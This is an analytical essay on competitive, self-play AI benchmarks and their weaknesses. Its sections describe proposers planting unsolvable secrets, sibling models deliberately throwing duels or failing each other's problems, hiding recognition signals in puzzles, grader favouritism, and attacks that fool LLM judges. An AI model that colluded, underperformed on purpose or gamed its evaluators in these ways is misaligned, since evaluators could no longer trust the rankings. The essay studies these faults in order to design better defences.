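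If a failed fresh attempt gave the opponent a point, as an invalid puzzle does, Claude Opus 4.8's margin per round would fall from +0.25 to about zero. A trained proposer might also learn to choose secrets that a fresh copy of itself would guess.

Requiring another model to solve the puzzle would close that loophole, but it would also limit the difficulty to what other models can solve. Henniger and Poesia's published results imply that counting only puzzles that at least one of their three fixed solvers could solve would exclude at least 207 of the 670 valid puzzles by GPT-5.4, the strongest proposer and the one that would lose the most. At least 108 of the excluded puzzles were solvable, because GPT-5.4 or its opponent had solved them.

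The independent solver can also be an ordinary program. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, conventional optimisation software solves each problem. This is reliable, but it limits the contest to problems that existing software can solve.

Banning the hash library would stop the puzzle at the start of this section, but a one-way function can be written without a library. DeepSeek V3.2's miniature RSA puzzle used only one line of arithmetic, and with a number hundreds of digits long the same line could hide a secret from everyone. A ban on all cryptography would remove about half of GPT-5.5's puzzles, nearly all of which were solvable. A ban on running submitted text as code would close a more dangerous loophole, but it would also remove the puzzles about self-reproducing programs, some of the most inventive in the collection.

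Isolation is the best protection against tampering. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break cryptographic algorithms, runs each model's finished attack in a clean environment and checks that the attack hasn't restarted the game. However, a sound attack can fail in the clean environment if it needs software that the model installed earlier. Isolation also doesn't protect against planted secrets, because they don't interfere with the checker.

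Rewarding proposers for tasks of medium difficulty removes the incentive to plant secrets. In one of Zhao and colleagues' task types, the proposer supplies a program and an input, Python computes the output, and the solver must find an input that produces it. A proposer could plant a secret by supplying a program that hashes the input, since Python would compute the hash, but it would gain nothing because a task that the solver never solves earns no reward.

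However, this reward can encourage other faults. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), some problems have no known answer, so the proposer is rewarded when some of the solver's attempts agree and others don't. It gets nothing if they all agree or if no two do. A planted secret would normally earn nothing, but the question about the round table could earn full reward, because some attempts would give 6 and others 24. Bailey and colleagues found that rewarding difficulty led to convoluted problems, and changing the reward can lead the proposer to a different shortcut. When the proposer in *CompassPlay* could see the problem behind its reference, up to 96% of its eligible problems were near copies of that problem.

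In a benchmark, the same rule would deny credit for a problem that is fair but too hard for every current solver, the kind a contest most needs to avoid saturation. An organiser could instead leave unsolved puzzles out of the ratings and credit their proposers if a later model solves them. A planted secret would then never earn points, but a proposer far ahead of its rivals might have to wait for them.

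## Can competitors favour or help one another?

A duel in The Token Games is zero-sum, so the two models cannot both gain by cooperating. In a tournament with many players, however, two models can help each other at the expense of a third.

### Throwing a match

Suppose four models, A1, A2, B and C, play a round robin, in which each pair meets once. A win earns one point and a draw half a point. A1 and A2 come from the same company. A1, A2 and B are equally good, so they draw with one another, and all three beat C.

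| Model | Points if everyone tries to win | Points if A2 loses to A1 on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The thrown match is still zero-sum, since A1 gains the half point that A2 gives up. But B drops from joint first to second without playing any worse, and the company has the outright winner. If only first place brings publicity, A2's lost half point doesn't matter to the company.

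In The Token Games, each of the 18 models plays 102 duels, six against each opponent. If a model deliberately lost all six to another from the same company instead of splitting them, the winner would gain about 20 rating points in an evenly matched pool, and more in a pool with many lopsided pairings. Claude Opus 4.8, in third place, is only 26 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the models are from Anthropic and five are from OpenAI, so each of those ten has four others from its own company that could help it.

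Throwing a duel would be easy and hard to notice, because a model could simply submit wrong sample solutions, which are common anyway.

### Failing a sibling's problems on purpose

In MathDuels, a model's rating as a proposer rises when more of the other 18 models fail the problems it sets. An accomplice can therefore help a sibling model by deliberately failing its problems, without playing a match against it.

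Suppose the 18 solvers are equally able and 14 of them solve a problem. The Rasch model then places its difficulty 174 × ln(14/4), or 218 points, below the solvers' ability. If one of the 14 gives a wrong answer on purpose, the gap falls to 174 × ln(13/5), or 166 points, so the problem looks 52 points harder.

If the accomplice does this to all 30 of its sibling's problems, the sibling's proposer rating rises by about 52 points and its overall rating by 26. Two accomplices would raise the overall rating by about 49 points, which is the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at the top of the MathDuels ranking. Each accomplice's solver rating would fall by about 52 points, but a company may accept this if the accomplice is an old or cheap model.

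The verifier model offers no protection here. It would examine the disagreement, find that the proposer was right and keep the problem.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking makes a favour even simpler. The proposer can accept a sibling's flawed answer, and no judge will ever see it.

### The prisoner's dilemma tournament of 2004

A team from the University of Southampton showed how well such help can work, in a contest between programs that people had written. The game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

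- If both cooperate, each gets 3 points.
- If both defect, each gets 1 point.
- If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

A match lasts about 200 rounds, and every program plays every other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this kind. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised a rerun for the 20th anniversary and let people enter more than one program.

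The Southampton programs recognised one another by opening each match with a prearranged sequence of moves, as Lewis (2004) explained in the university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*. When a helper recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. The leader earned nearly 1,000 points from such a match, compared with 600 if both had cooperated throughout, and the helper earned almost nothing. The helpers always defected against outsiders, which limited an outsider to about 200 points.

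*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter by two rival entrants, Slany and Kienreich, lists the top five places in the main league.

| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM (standard program) | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Slany and Kienreich) | 100,604 |

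Accounts differ on how many of the 223 entries belonged to Southampton. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, Wired, 2004) gives 60. Slany and Kienreich count 112, but they aren't sure that all of these colluded.

The scores fit the smaller number much better. GRIM cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. If 112 opponents had defected against it throughout, it would have earned only about 22,400 points from them and needed an average of about 705 from each of its other matches to reach its total. Unbroken cooperation earns only 600 per match. With 60 such opponents, it would have needed about 544, which is plausible.

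Nick Jennings, one of the team's leaders, told Grossman that about 20 entries would have been enough instead of 60. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), the Southampton team, tested smaller groups in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*. In simulated tournaments against 18 outsiders, a member of a team with one leader and three helpers won at least 96% of the time. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders. Without helpers, that strategy came only sixth of 18 in the noisy version of the game.

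In that version, about one move in ten goes wrong at random, which could spoil the opening signal. The team used a method from telecommunications to design a 15-move signal that a partner could still read if up to three of the moves had gone wrong. The partners recognised each other in about 89% of matches.

Kendall told Grossman that the rules allowed this, but that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the strategy would beat tit-for-tat in the original version. The main problem with collusion for anyone reading a ranking is that a program's score doesn't show how well it would do alone. StarSN's score reflects its helpers' play as well as its own, and without them it would be an ordinary program.

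People agreed on Southampton's signal in advance. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) examines whether learning agents could develop collusion by themselves, communicating only through their moves. Its round robin encourages collusion by giving the winner the payoffs of all the players. Language models could also learn to collude without their makers planning it, if training rewarded a whole family of models whenever one member came first.

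### When a favour is only a high mark

In peer grading, the competing models mark one another's work, so a model can help another with less risk to its own score. A model that throws a match loses points, but a grader that gives a related model 90 instead of 70 loses none unless the scoring rule penalises inaccurate marking.

In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models take turns to write a question and a reference answer. The other seven answer it, and all eight mark every answer except their own. In mathematics, they rank the answers, with six points for first place, five for second and so on. In programming, they give marks out of 100 for qualities such as correctness, speed and readability. Five runs produced 1,960 marks in each subject.

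Guo and colleagues rely on averaging to reduce the effect of a biased mark. Each answer has seven graders, so a grader that adds 20 points to a sibling's marks raises the sibling's average by 2.9. In programming, an increase of that size would have lifted o1 from fifth place to third.

A different way of combining rankings gives a single grader less influence. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models rank six anonymous answers, including their own, in shuffled order. They combined the rankings by the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the final ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a grader orders a pair of answers the opposite way. If five graders put X just above Y and the sixth puts X last, the sixth adds only one disagreement about that pair, the same as if it had put X just below Y.

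When Gao and colleagues excluded each model's ranking of itself, no model's average place moved by more than about 0.3 on three of their test sets, but two of each model's five remaining graders were still its siblings. The Kemeny–Young method also offers little protection against a bloc, because four graders that agreed, out of six, would decide the order of every pair. Gao and colleagues leave strategic behaviour by the graders to future work.

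### Grading the graders

*The Metanym Game*, by Nordfors (2026), also scores the graders. The task is to write a paragraph with blanks that can be filled in different ways to make true statements about several unrelated subjects. In one example, a traveller follows a local signal towards a goal. The traveller can be a bacterium following a chemical gradient to food or a climber following a slope to a summit.

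Twelve models each wrote 25 such passages and marked everyone else's from 1 to 10. A program then arranged the marks for factual accuracy in a table with a row for each grader and a column for each passage. It subtracted each grader's average from its row, so that lenient and strict graders became comparable. It then looked for numbers u and v that best fit

mark ≈ σ × u × v,

where u belongs to the grader, v belongs to the passage and σ is a constant that sets the scale. This is the first step of a singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table into simple patterns. Nordfors reads u as the grader's competence and v as the passage's accuracy. A grader that follows the common pattern gets a high u. A grader that gives every passage the same mark gets a u of zero, because its row contains only zeros after the subtraction. This measure of competence makes up a quarter of a model's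 total score.

The method assumes that truth is the only thing competent graders have in common, but graders from the same family may also share a taste in style. Suppose passages W and X are accurate, while Y and Z contain errors. Three graders from one family like the style of W and Y and overlook the errors. Two independent graders judge accuracy correctly.

| | W (accurate) | X (accurate) | Y (wrong) | Z (wrong) | Competence (u) |
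|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three family graders | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Each of two independent graders | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Simple average | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4 | |
| Average weighted by competence | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | |

The simple average wrongly ranks Y above X, and weighting the graders by competence makes the error worse. The family's preferences are the most common pattern in the table, so the method rates the family as competent and ignores the two graders that were right.

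A family doesn't need a majority of the graders to prevail, because the method corrects for a grader's average mark but not for how widely its marks vary. If two biased graders gave marks of 2 and 10 while three accurate ones gave 4 and 8, the biased graders' ranking would prevail.

### Who sits on the Metanym council?

The five models with the highest totals form a council, whose marks determine the official ratings. Its members are Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 and 4.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the 12 entrants come from OpenAI, but none of them is on the council. The paper's sample verdict has Claude Sonnet 4 on the council in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. All graders also mark against a fixed reference written by Claude Opus 4.5.

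This could be a cluster of similar models being mistaken for a competent majority, but it could also be because the six OpenAI entrants are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are older and weaker than the strongest models on the council. Nordfors recalculated the writers' accuracy ratings, leaving out each company's graders in turn, and the order hardly changed. With only Google and OpenAI models as graders, the Claude models still came out on top. This is good evidence that their high ratings as writers do not depend on favours from one another.

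The competence scores, which help decide who gets a seat, are less secure. Nordfors notes that the Anthropic and Google groups are hard to separate in the leading pattern. Over three runs of the game, one council member's competence score fell from 4.68 to 3.81 to 0.01, and in the third run no single pattern clearly stood out. Pooling the runs gives a clearer pattern, but that pattern reflects whatever the graders had in common, which may not be accuracy.

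A grader also scores lower for being right when the others are wrong. Nordfors simulated a grader that matched the consensus exactly, and it scored 5.15 for competence. When it reversed its verdict on a fifth of the passages, its score fell to 3.79. It would have received the same score if every reversal had been correct.

### Can a contest pay graders to be honest?

Economists have studied this problem under the name of peer prediction. Peer prediction schemes pay graders according to how well their reports predict one another's, without needing an answer key. The payments are designed so that a grader does best by being honest if the others are honest too.

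Rewarding graders simply for agreeing with each other does not ensure that they grade honestly. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two graders each have an 80% chance of judging an answer correctly, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. But if both call every answer correct, they always agree. Neither can then score higher by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium, but an uninformative one because the marks reveal nothing about the answers.

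One remedy is to subtract the rate at which the two graders' marks match when they grade different answers. This removes the reward for giving every answer the same mark.

| What both graders do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Call every answer correct | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mark at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
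| Approve long answers and reject short ones | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row assumes that half of the answers are long and that length is unrelated to correctness. The strategy in that row scores almost three times as much as honest judgement. Any feature that both graders can see, including a company's typical style, will work the same way.

The graders don't need to plan this. Two models that learned the same preference for long answers in training will get the higher reward while appearing to judge honestly. The Metanym Game likewise gives no credit for constant marks but rewards any pattern the graders share. Peer prediction therefore works best when graders make independent mistakes, which is least likely when they come from the same model family.

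### Do models favour their own family?

Henniger and Poesia tested whether solvers in The Token Games did better on puzzles from their own lab's models. Their statistical model predicted a solver's success from its strength, the proposer's strength and whether the two came from the same lab. The odds of success were 1.03 times as high when the labs matched, a difference of about half a percentage point. When they shuffled the lab labels at random, they usually found an effect at least this large (p = 0.87).

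This is good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but it's weaker evidence against collusion. A solver that recognised a familiar kind of puzzle would succeed more often against its siblings, while one that colluded with them would fail more often, and the two effects could cancel out. A single figure for all the labs could also hide favouritism among one lab's models. And the test covers only solving, so it would miss a proposer that helped a sibling by submitting invalid puzzles.

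In League of LLMs, Guo and colleagues found that the three OpenAI models gave programming answers from their own family an average score of 79.94, compared with 70.94 for other answers (p = 0.027). DeepSeek's two models showed a gap of only 0.85 points.

A gap like this could simply mean that OpenAI's answers were better, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The other graders' marks show how much of it is favouritism, and they can be calculated from the published averages because every grader marked the same number of answers from each of the other models.

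| Family | Gap in the family's own marks | Gap in the other graders' marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +9.0 | +7.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | +0.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 |

Graders from other companies also preferred OpenAI's answers, by seven points, so about two points of the OpenAI models' own preference could be favouritism. The other graders rated DeepSeek's answers slightly below average, while DeepSeek's models rated them slightly above, so DeepSeek's possible favouritism is at least as large as OpenAI's. With only eight models, both differences could be due to chance. The published contrast between the two families therefore mostly reflects how good their answers were.

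### Collusion, shared taste and shared errors

Even a real preference for siblings would not prove collusion, because any of three behaviours could raise a family's marks. A grader may recognise a sibling's answer and deliberately help it. It may favour a style learned from similar training data without identifying who wrote the answer. Or it may make the same mistake as its sibling and therefore approve a wrong answer.

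An experiment could show whether a grader gives high marks because it favours a company, prefers a certain style or shares the errors in the answers. An organiser could give the grader the same answers with the true authors' names, with false names and with no names. If the high marks depend on the names, the grader is favouring a company. If they depend on the text, the organiser could have an unrelated model rewrite the answers in a neutral style. A fall in marks would then be due to style, while wrong answers that still get high marks would suggest that the grader makes the same errors.

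Match behaviour alone can wrongly suggest collusion, as Slany and Kienreich found in 2005. They entered a league that allowed each participant only one program, and they suspected a secret team when two programs near the bottom seemed to sacrifice themselves to the winner. But the same two programs also gave way to Slany and Kienreich's own program, OmegaTitForTat, which had no such arrangement. The two researchers concluded that the moves a forgiving program makes to restore cooperation had accidentally triggered the generous behaviour.

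### Which defences work?

Anonymity is easy to implement and stops a grader from looking for a related model's name, but it can't stop models from recognising one another by what they write. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 wrote all 28 puzzles labelled as elliptic-curve cryptography, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 11 about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation. A solver that knew these habits could often guess which model had written a puzzle. A deliberate signal would be even harder to remove. Southampton's programs signalled to one another with 15 moves that could each take only two values, and a puzzle has far more room for a signal because it contains hundreds of characters. An organiser could rename the variables and delete the comments, but a proposer could hide the signal in its choice of numbers.

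Random assignment limits favouritism more in grading than in duels. A model that meets random opponents still faces its siblings in the same share of its duels on average, so the average benefit of a thrown duel doesn't change. Random panels of graders, however, make it harder for a family to control a result. If four of 12 graders are siblings and the organiser draws five at random for each answer, the siblings have a majority on only 15% of the panels, though their shared taste can still shift the average on others.

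Outside solvers are a good check on problems that a sibling may have failed on purpose. The three fixed solvers in The Token Games ranked the proposers almost exactly as the duels did, and large favours would have made the two rankings differ more. But one of these solvers, Grok 4 Fast, was also a contestant, and the other two, GPT-5.4 Nano and a Qwen model, came from companies with models in the contest. Solvers from companies with no entrant would make this check more convincing. For peer grading, an organiser could mix in some answers already known to be right or wrong and see which graders notice. This would catch a cluster with shared errors, but it would bring back a small answer key.

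Organisers can also audit the results. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) does this for the noisy league of 2005. By then the rules capped each participant at 20 programs, and Au identified three teams that had each entered one leader and 19 helpers. Au recalculated the scores after removing equal numbers of helpers from each team. Once nine helpers had been removed from each, a program called DBSz replaced the winning leader in first place.

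DBSz was Au's own entry, and Au had also submitted 20 programs. To check whether those programs had sabotaged rivals, Au repeated the calculation with most of them removed. Most rivals' scores fell, so the programs had been helping them. The check is convincing, and anyone with the full table of results can repeat it.

Small favours would be much harder to detect. In The Token Games, a proposer sets each sibling 42 puzzles, of which about 30 are valid. A typical solver fails about seven of the valid ones, but could easily fail five or nine by chance. If a sibling deliberately failed three more, the total would hardly look suspicious, but those three points could decide one or two close duels.

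The surest protection against such favours is to leave matches and marks between siblings out of the ratings. In The Token Games, this would remove 23 of the 153 pairings (15%), and the Bradley–Terry method can still rate models that have faced different opponents. In MathDuels, the organisers could ignore siblings' answers when they measure a problem's difficulty.

But the organisers have to know which models are siblings. Two companies could agree to help each other, or one could train its model on another's outputs, giving it the same preferences and errors. An entrant could also use a false name. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich entered colluding programs under an invented name, Constantin Ionescu. The organisers apparently never noticed, and a member of the same secret team came fifth in the main league the following year.

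## How do competitive scores compare with judged benchmarks?

External judges can also unfairly favour some models, and they have other faults that contests are meant to avoid. A language model comparing two answers may favour the one it reads first (position bias), the longer one (length bias) or the one most like its own writing (self-preference). If a judge has a mild position bias and picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first will look about 70 Elo points stronger than an equally good opponent.

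*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to counter all three while keeping judges. One model writes a question. Two others answer it, criticise each other and ask follow-up questions over three rounds, and then five top-ranked models vote on the winner. The researchers randomise the speaking order, cut off overlong answers and bar judges from the same model family as a contestant.

The judges also read one another's verdicts before the final vote. This raised from 53% to 64% the chance that two randomly chosen judges agreed, close to the 67% agreement between human raters on an earlier test. But judges may agree more because they copy each other. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels of identical models became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus.

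### Passing an empty answer

An AI judge can be wrong even when the task doesn't depend on taste. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and only had to decide whether the reply matched the answer. The model's replies shrank to openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking them correct.

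They then gave a range of judges ten empty replies, including a blank space and a colon. The results below are for a set of factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | Average share of empty replies passed | Share passed for the most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
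| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Larger judges were often worse, as with the two Qwen models. Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help, and neither did a majority vote over several attempts. A program that tests answers, like the one in The Token Games, would accept a lone colon only if it solved the puzzle.

This fault looks largely fixable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues retrained two judges on 180,000 marked replies, including 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a solution and were labelled "wrong". The smaller judge passed none of the empty replies on the questions in the table and still agreed closely with human markers. The larger judge passed a lone comma about 5% of the time on another set of questions.

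Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defences across 13 models. The attacks altered a poor answer to raise its score, for instance by adding instructions to the judge or fake reasoning. Splitting words into unusual pieces blocked the most attacks but made ordinary judging much worse. Having a model screen each answer was a better compromise, but it required an extra model call each time. Stronger judges were not consistently more resistant to attack.

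### Correcting a judge's totals

An organiser can also accept that the judge makes mistakes and correct the total. Let θ be the true share of answers that are wrong, t the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = f + (t − f)θ.

If t is 90%, f is 10% and the judge flags 26% of answers, the true failure rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%.

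The organiser has to estimate t and f from human-marked answers, and the estimates are erratic when there are few such answers. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit t and f to plausible ranges and estimate all three quantities together. A version that also groups verdicts by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% less mean squared error than the strongest rival method, with the largest gains where human marks were scarce. The method corrects the overall rate but not individual verdicts, and people have to mark a new sample for each model.

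### Gaming a human vote

Selective reporting can distort a leaderboard even when the judges are human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high.

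Some companies also had much more of the arena's data than others. Even a limited amount of extra data could produce relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. These gains may reflect a better fit to the arena's users rather than a better model.

Replacing the voters with a program would not fix either problem. Ratings near the top of The Token Games have a margin of error of roughly 100 points, or a standard error of about 50, so a company that privately entered 27 equally strong versions of a model and published only the best result could expect to gain about 100 points by chance. It could also train on the published duels. A contest therefore needs a rule against withdrawing results as much as an arena does.

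### Do the rankings agree?

The usual check on a new benchmark is whether it ranks models in much the same order as established ones. Most of the established tests used for this purpose have answer keys or automatic checks instead of judges. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

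| Contest | Outside test | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 |
| The Token Games | SWE-Bench Pro (work on real code) | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| The Token Games | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| The Token Games | TextQuests (text adventures) | 14 | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.96 |
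| The Token Games | ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | HMMT 2025 (maths contest) | 8 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | BRUMO 2025 (maths contest) | 8 | 0.83 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | AIME 2025 (maths contest) | 8 | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.95 |

The intervals for The Token Games are wide because they account for the choice of models. Marro and colleagues resampled only the mathematical topics, so their narrower intervals don't reflect the uncertainty from having just eight models.

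Henniger and Poesia tested 15 correlations between three ratings and five outside tests. According to the figures in their appendix, five of these are not significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, although they write that all 15 are. The correction multiplies each p-value by 15, which raises the one for HLE from 0.0065 to 0.098, above the usual limit of 0.05. All 15 are significant under a milder correction.

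### How an unequal pool inflates agreement

The eight models in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking fall into three groups. Four were leading models of late 2025. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4 and GPT-4o were clearly weaker, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was weaker still. Suppose a test puts the groups in the right order but arranges the models within each group at random. On average, Σd² would be 10 for the group of four, 4 for the group of three and 0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so

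ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (8 × 63) = 0.83.

The published correlations run from 0.82 to 0.85. A test that could only tell the three groups apart would produce correlations about as high. The contest may be a better test than that, because luck in the ratings lowers a correlation, but these figures can't show whether it is.

The same problem affects The Token Games. Among its five leaders, the published scores correlate at 0.1 with HLE and between −0.2 and 0.4 with the other four tests. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate. But most readers want a new benchmark to show the order of the leaders, and they can learn little about that from the overall correlations.

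Price is a useful baseline. Ranking the models in The Token Games by price per unit of output gives a correlation of about 0.4 with HLE and 0.6 with ARC-AGI. The duel rankings correlate more strongly with these benchmarks than price does, but the advantage is smaller than it might seem if the duels were compared with zero correlation.

Scores on HLE and ARC-AGI correlate much more closely with each other than either set does with scores from the duels. Across the 13 models with scores on every test, the correlation between HLE and ARC-AGI is 0.96, while the duels' correlation is 0.78 with HLE and 0.84 with ARC-AGI. Henniger and Poesia estimate that luck in the duels lowers the latter two correlations by at most 0.01, so the duels probably measure something partly different.

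The largest disagreements give a clue to what that is.

| Model | Place on HLE, of 14 | Place in the duels, of the same 14 | Invalid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 10 | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 12 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 6 | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 3% |

The two models that did worse in the duels set many invalid puzzles, and the two that did better set very few. The penalty for invalid puzzles probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the models' success as solvers correlates with their HLE scores at only 0.70.

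Agreement with an old benchmark is weak evidence that a new one is valid. A contest that reproduced the HLE ranking exactly would offer fresh questions but no new information about the models. When the rankings differ, the contest ranking may reflect a real difference between the models or may be wrong, and the correlation doesn't show which. A better test would be whether contest scores predict something of independent interest, such as how well models do paid work.

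### Is setting problems a separate skill?

Most fixed tests don't score models on how well they write problems. The correlation between success at solving problems and success at proposing them is 0.81 in The Token Games, 0.69 in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and 0.59 in the ratings that Xu and colleagues published for the 19 models in MathDuels. The two skills are clearly related, but a model's score on one is a poor substitute for its score on the other.

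In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 is the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best proposer. The two rankings differ more lower down, where Grok 4.20 is seventh as a solver but last as a proposer, and Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort is last as a solver but eighth as a proposer.

However, setting problems means something different in each contest. In MathDuels, Gemini 3 Flash lost 680 points as a solver but only 175 as a proposer when its reasoning effort was lowered. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern in The Token Games, where at low effort it remained a strong solver but its success rate as a proposer fell from 38% to under 10%. The scoring rules probably explain much of the contrast. A MathDuels proposer can get credit for a hard problem that it answered wrongly, whereas a proposer in The Token Games loses a point for a wrong answer to its own problem. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the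 proposer's rating also depends on finding errors in other models' answers.

It is also unclear which outside abilities each role reflects. Henniger and Poesia argue that their duels test reasoning more than programming, partly because proposers' win rates correlate at 0.90 with ARC-AGI but only 0.57 with SWE-Bench Pro. When they instead give each role its own Elo rating, the solver rating correlates more strongly than the proposer rating with ARC-AGI (0.90 against 0.84) and less strongly with SWE-Bench Pro (0.68 against 0.72). With only 13 or 14 models, differences of this size may be due to chance.

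Marro and colleagues warn against treating the proposer's rating as a measure of general ability, since a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily a better model. The rating is most relevant to people who want a model to write exams, test software or suggest research problems. Even for them, difficulty is only part of what makes a problem good.

### Separation at the top

Contests are supposed to keep separating the best models after fixed tests have saturated. Henniger and Poesia support this by comparing the spread among their five leading models with the full range of models' scores on each test. The five span 29% of that range in the duels, 16% on HLE and 7% on GPQA Diamond, where they all score between 91% and 94%.

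Their published scores for the other three tests make the duels look less unusual. The same five models span 34% of the range on ARC-AGI, 31% on SWE-Bench Pro and 27% on TextQuests. The spread in the duels also depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which is about 300 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Without it, the other four span only about 10% of the original range.

The duels separate GPT-5.4 from its rivals, and repeated trials confirmed its lead. They have a clear advantage over GPQA Diamond, where the top scores are already close to the maximum. The evidence doesn't show that the duels separate leading models better than a fixed test that is still hard.

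### What does a contest cost?

The 918 duels of The Token Games cost $2,348 in model usage fees, of which GPT-5.4 accounted for $401 and Grok 4 Fast for less than $2. A single round would have given nearly the same ranking for a third of the price. HLE's $500,000 prize pool would have paid for more than 200 full tournaments.

The comparison is too favorable to the duels. HLE's prize money paid for expert questions that anyone can reuse, including many in subjects where a short program can't check the answers. The figure for the duels leaves out the researchers' time and the later tests of the puzzles' difficulty.

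Costs also rise quickly as the pool grows, because every model meets every other. At the average price of a duel, adding one model to the 18 would cost about $280. Doubling the pool to 36 would quadruple the total to about $9,700. Auto-Arena avoids most of this growth with a Swiss-style tournament, in which each model meets only a few opponents of similar rank. With 18 models, each would face five opponents instead of 17, which would cut the number of pairings from 153 to 45.

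When a contest needs human rulings, they can cost more than the computing. Marro and colleagues spent about $3,300 on model fees, while their 90 hours of human rulings would cost $4,500 at $50 an hour.

### What do contests leave out?

A duel rewards an answer that works, even if its explanation is unhelpful. Across nine models released in 2023 and 2024, GPQA scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena votes, so correct answers can be quite different from the answers people prefer. Voters may be swayed by style, but they also notice whether a reply is clear or pleasant to read, which no program in these contests measures.

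The scoring rules don't reward honesty about uncertainty either. In The Token Games and MathDuels, a solver that answers "I don't know" scores the same as one that makes up a wrong answer. Since a guess is sometimes right, guessing is the better strategy. Few of the contests test safety, and those that do still need someone to decide what counts as harmful help.

Another gap is between competitive scores and usefulness at work. GPT-5.4 won The Token Games by a wide margin but came only sixth of 14 on SWE-Bench Pro, behind three Claude models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which extends beyond code to freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one from a paid professional. Claude Opus 4.8 matched or beat the professional on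 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 ranks higher, with ratings that imply it would beat Claude Opus 4.8 about 65% of the time. Both differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that the rankings differ.

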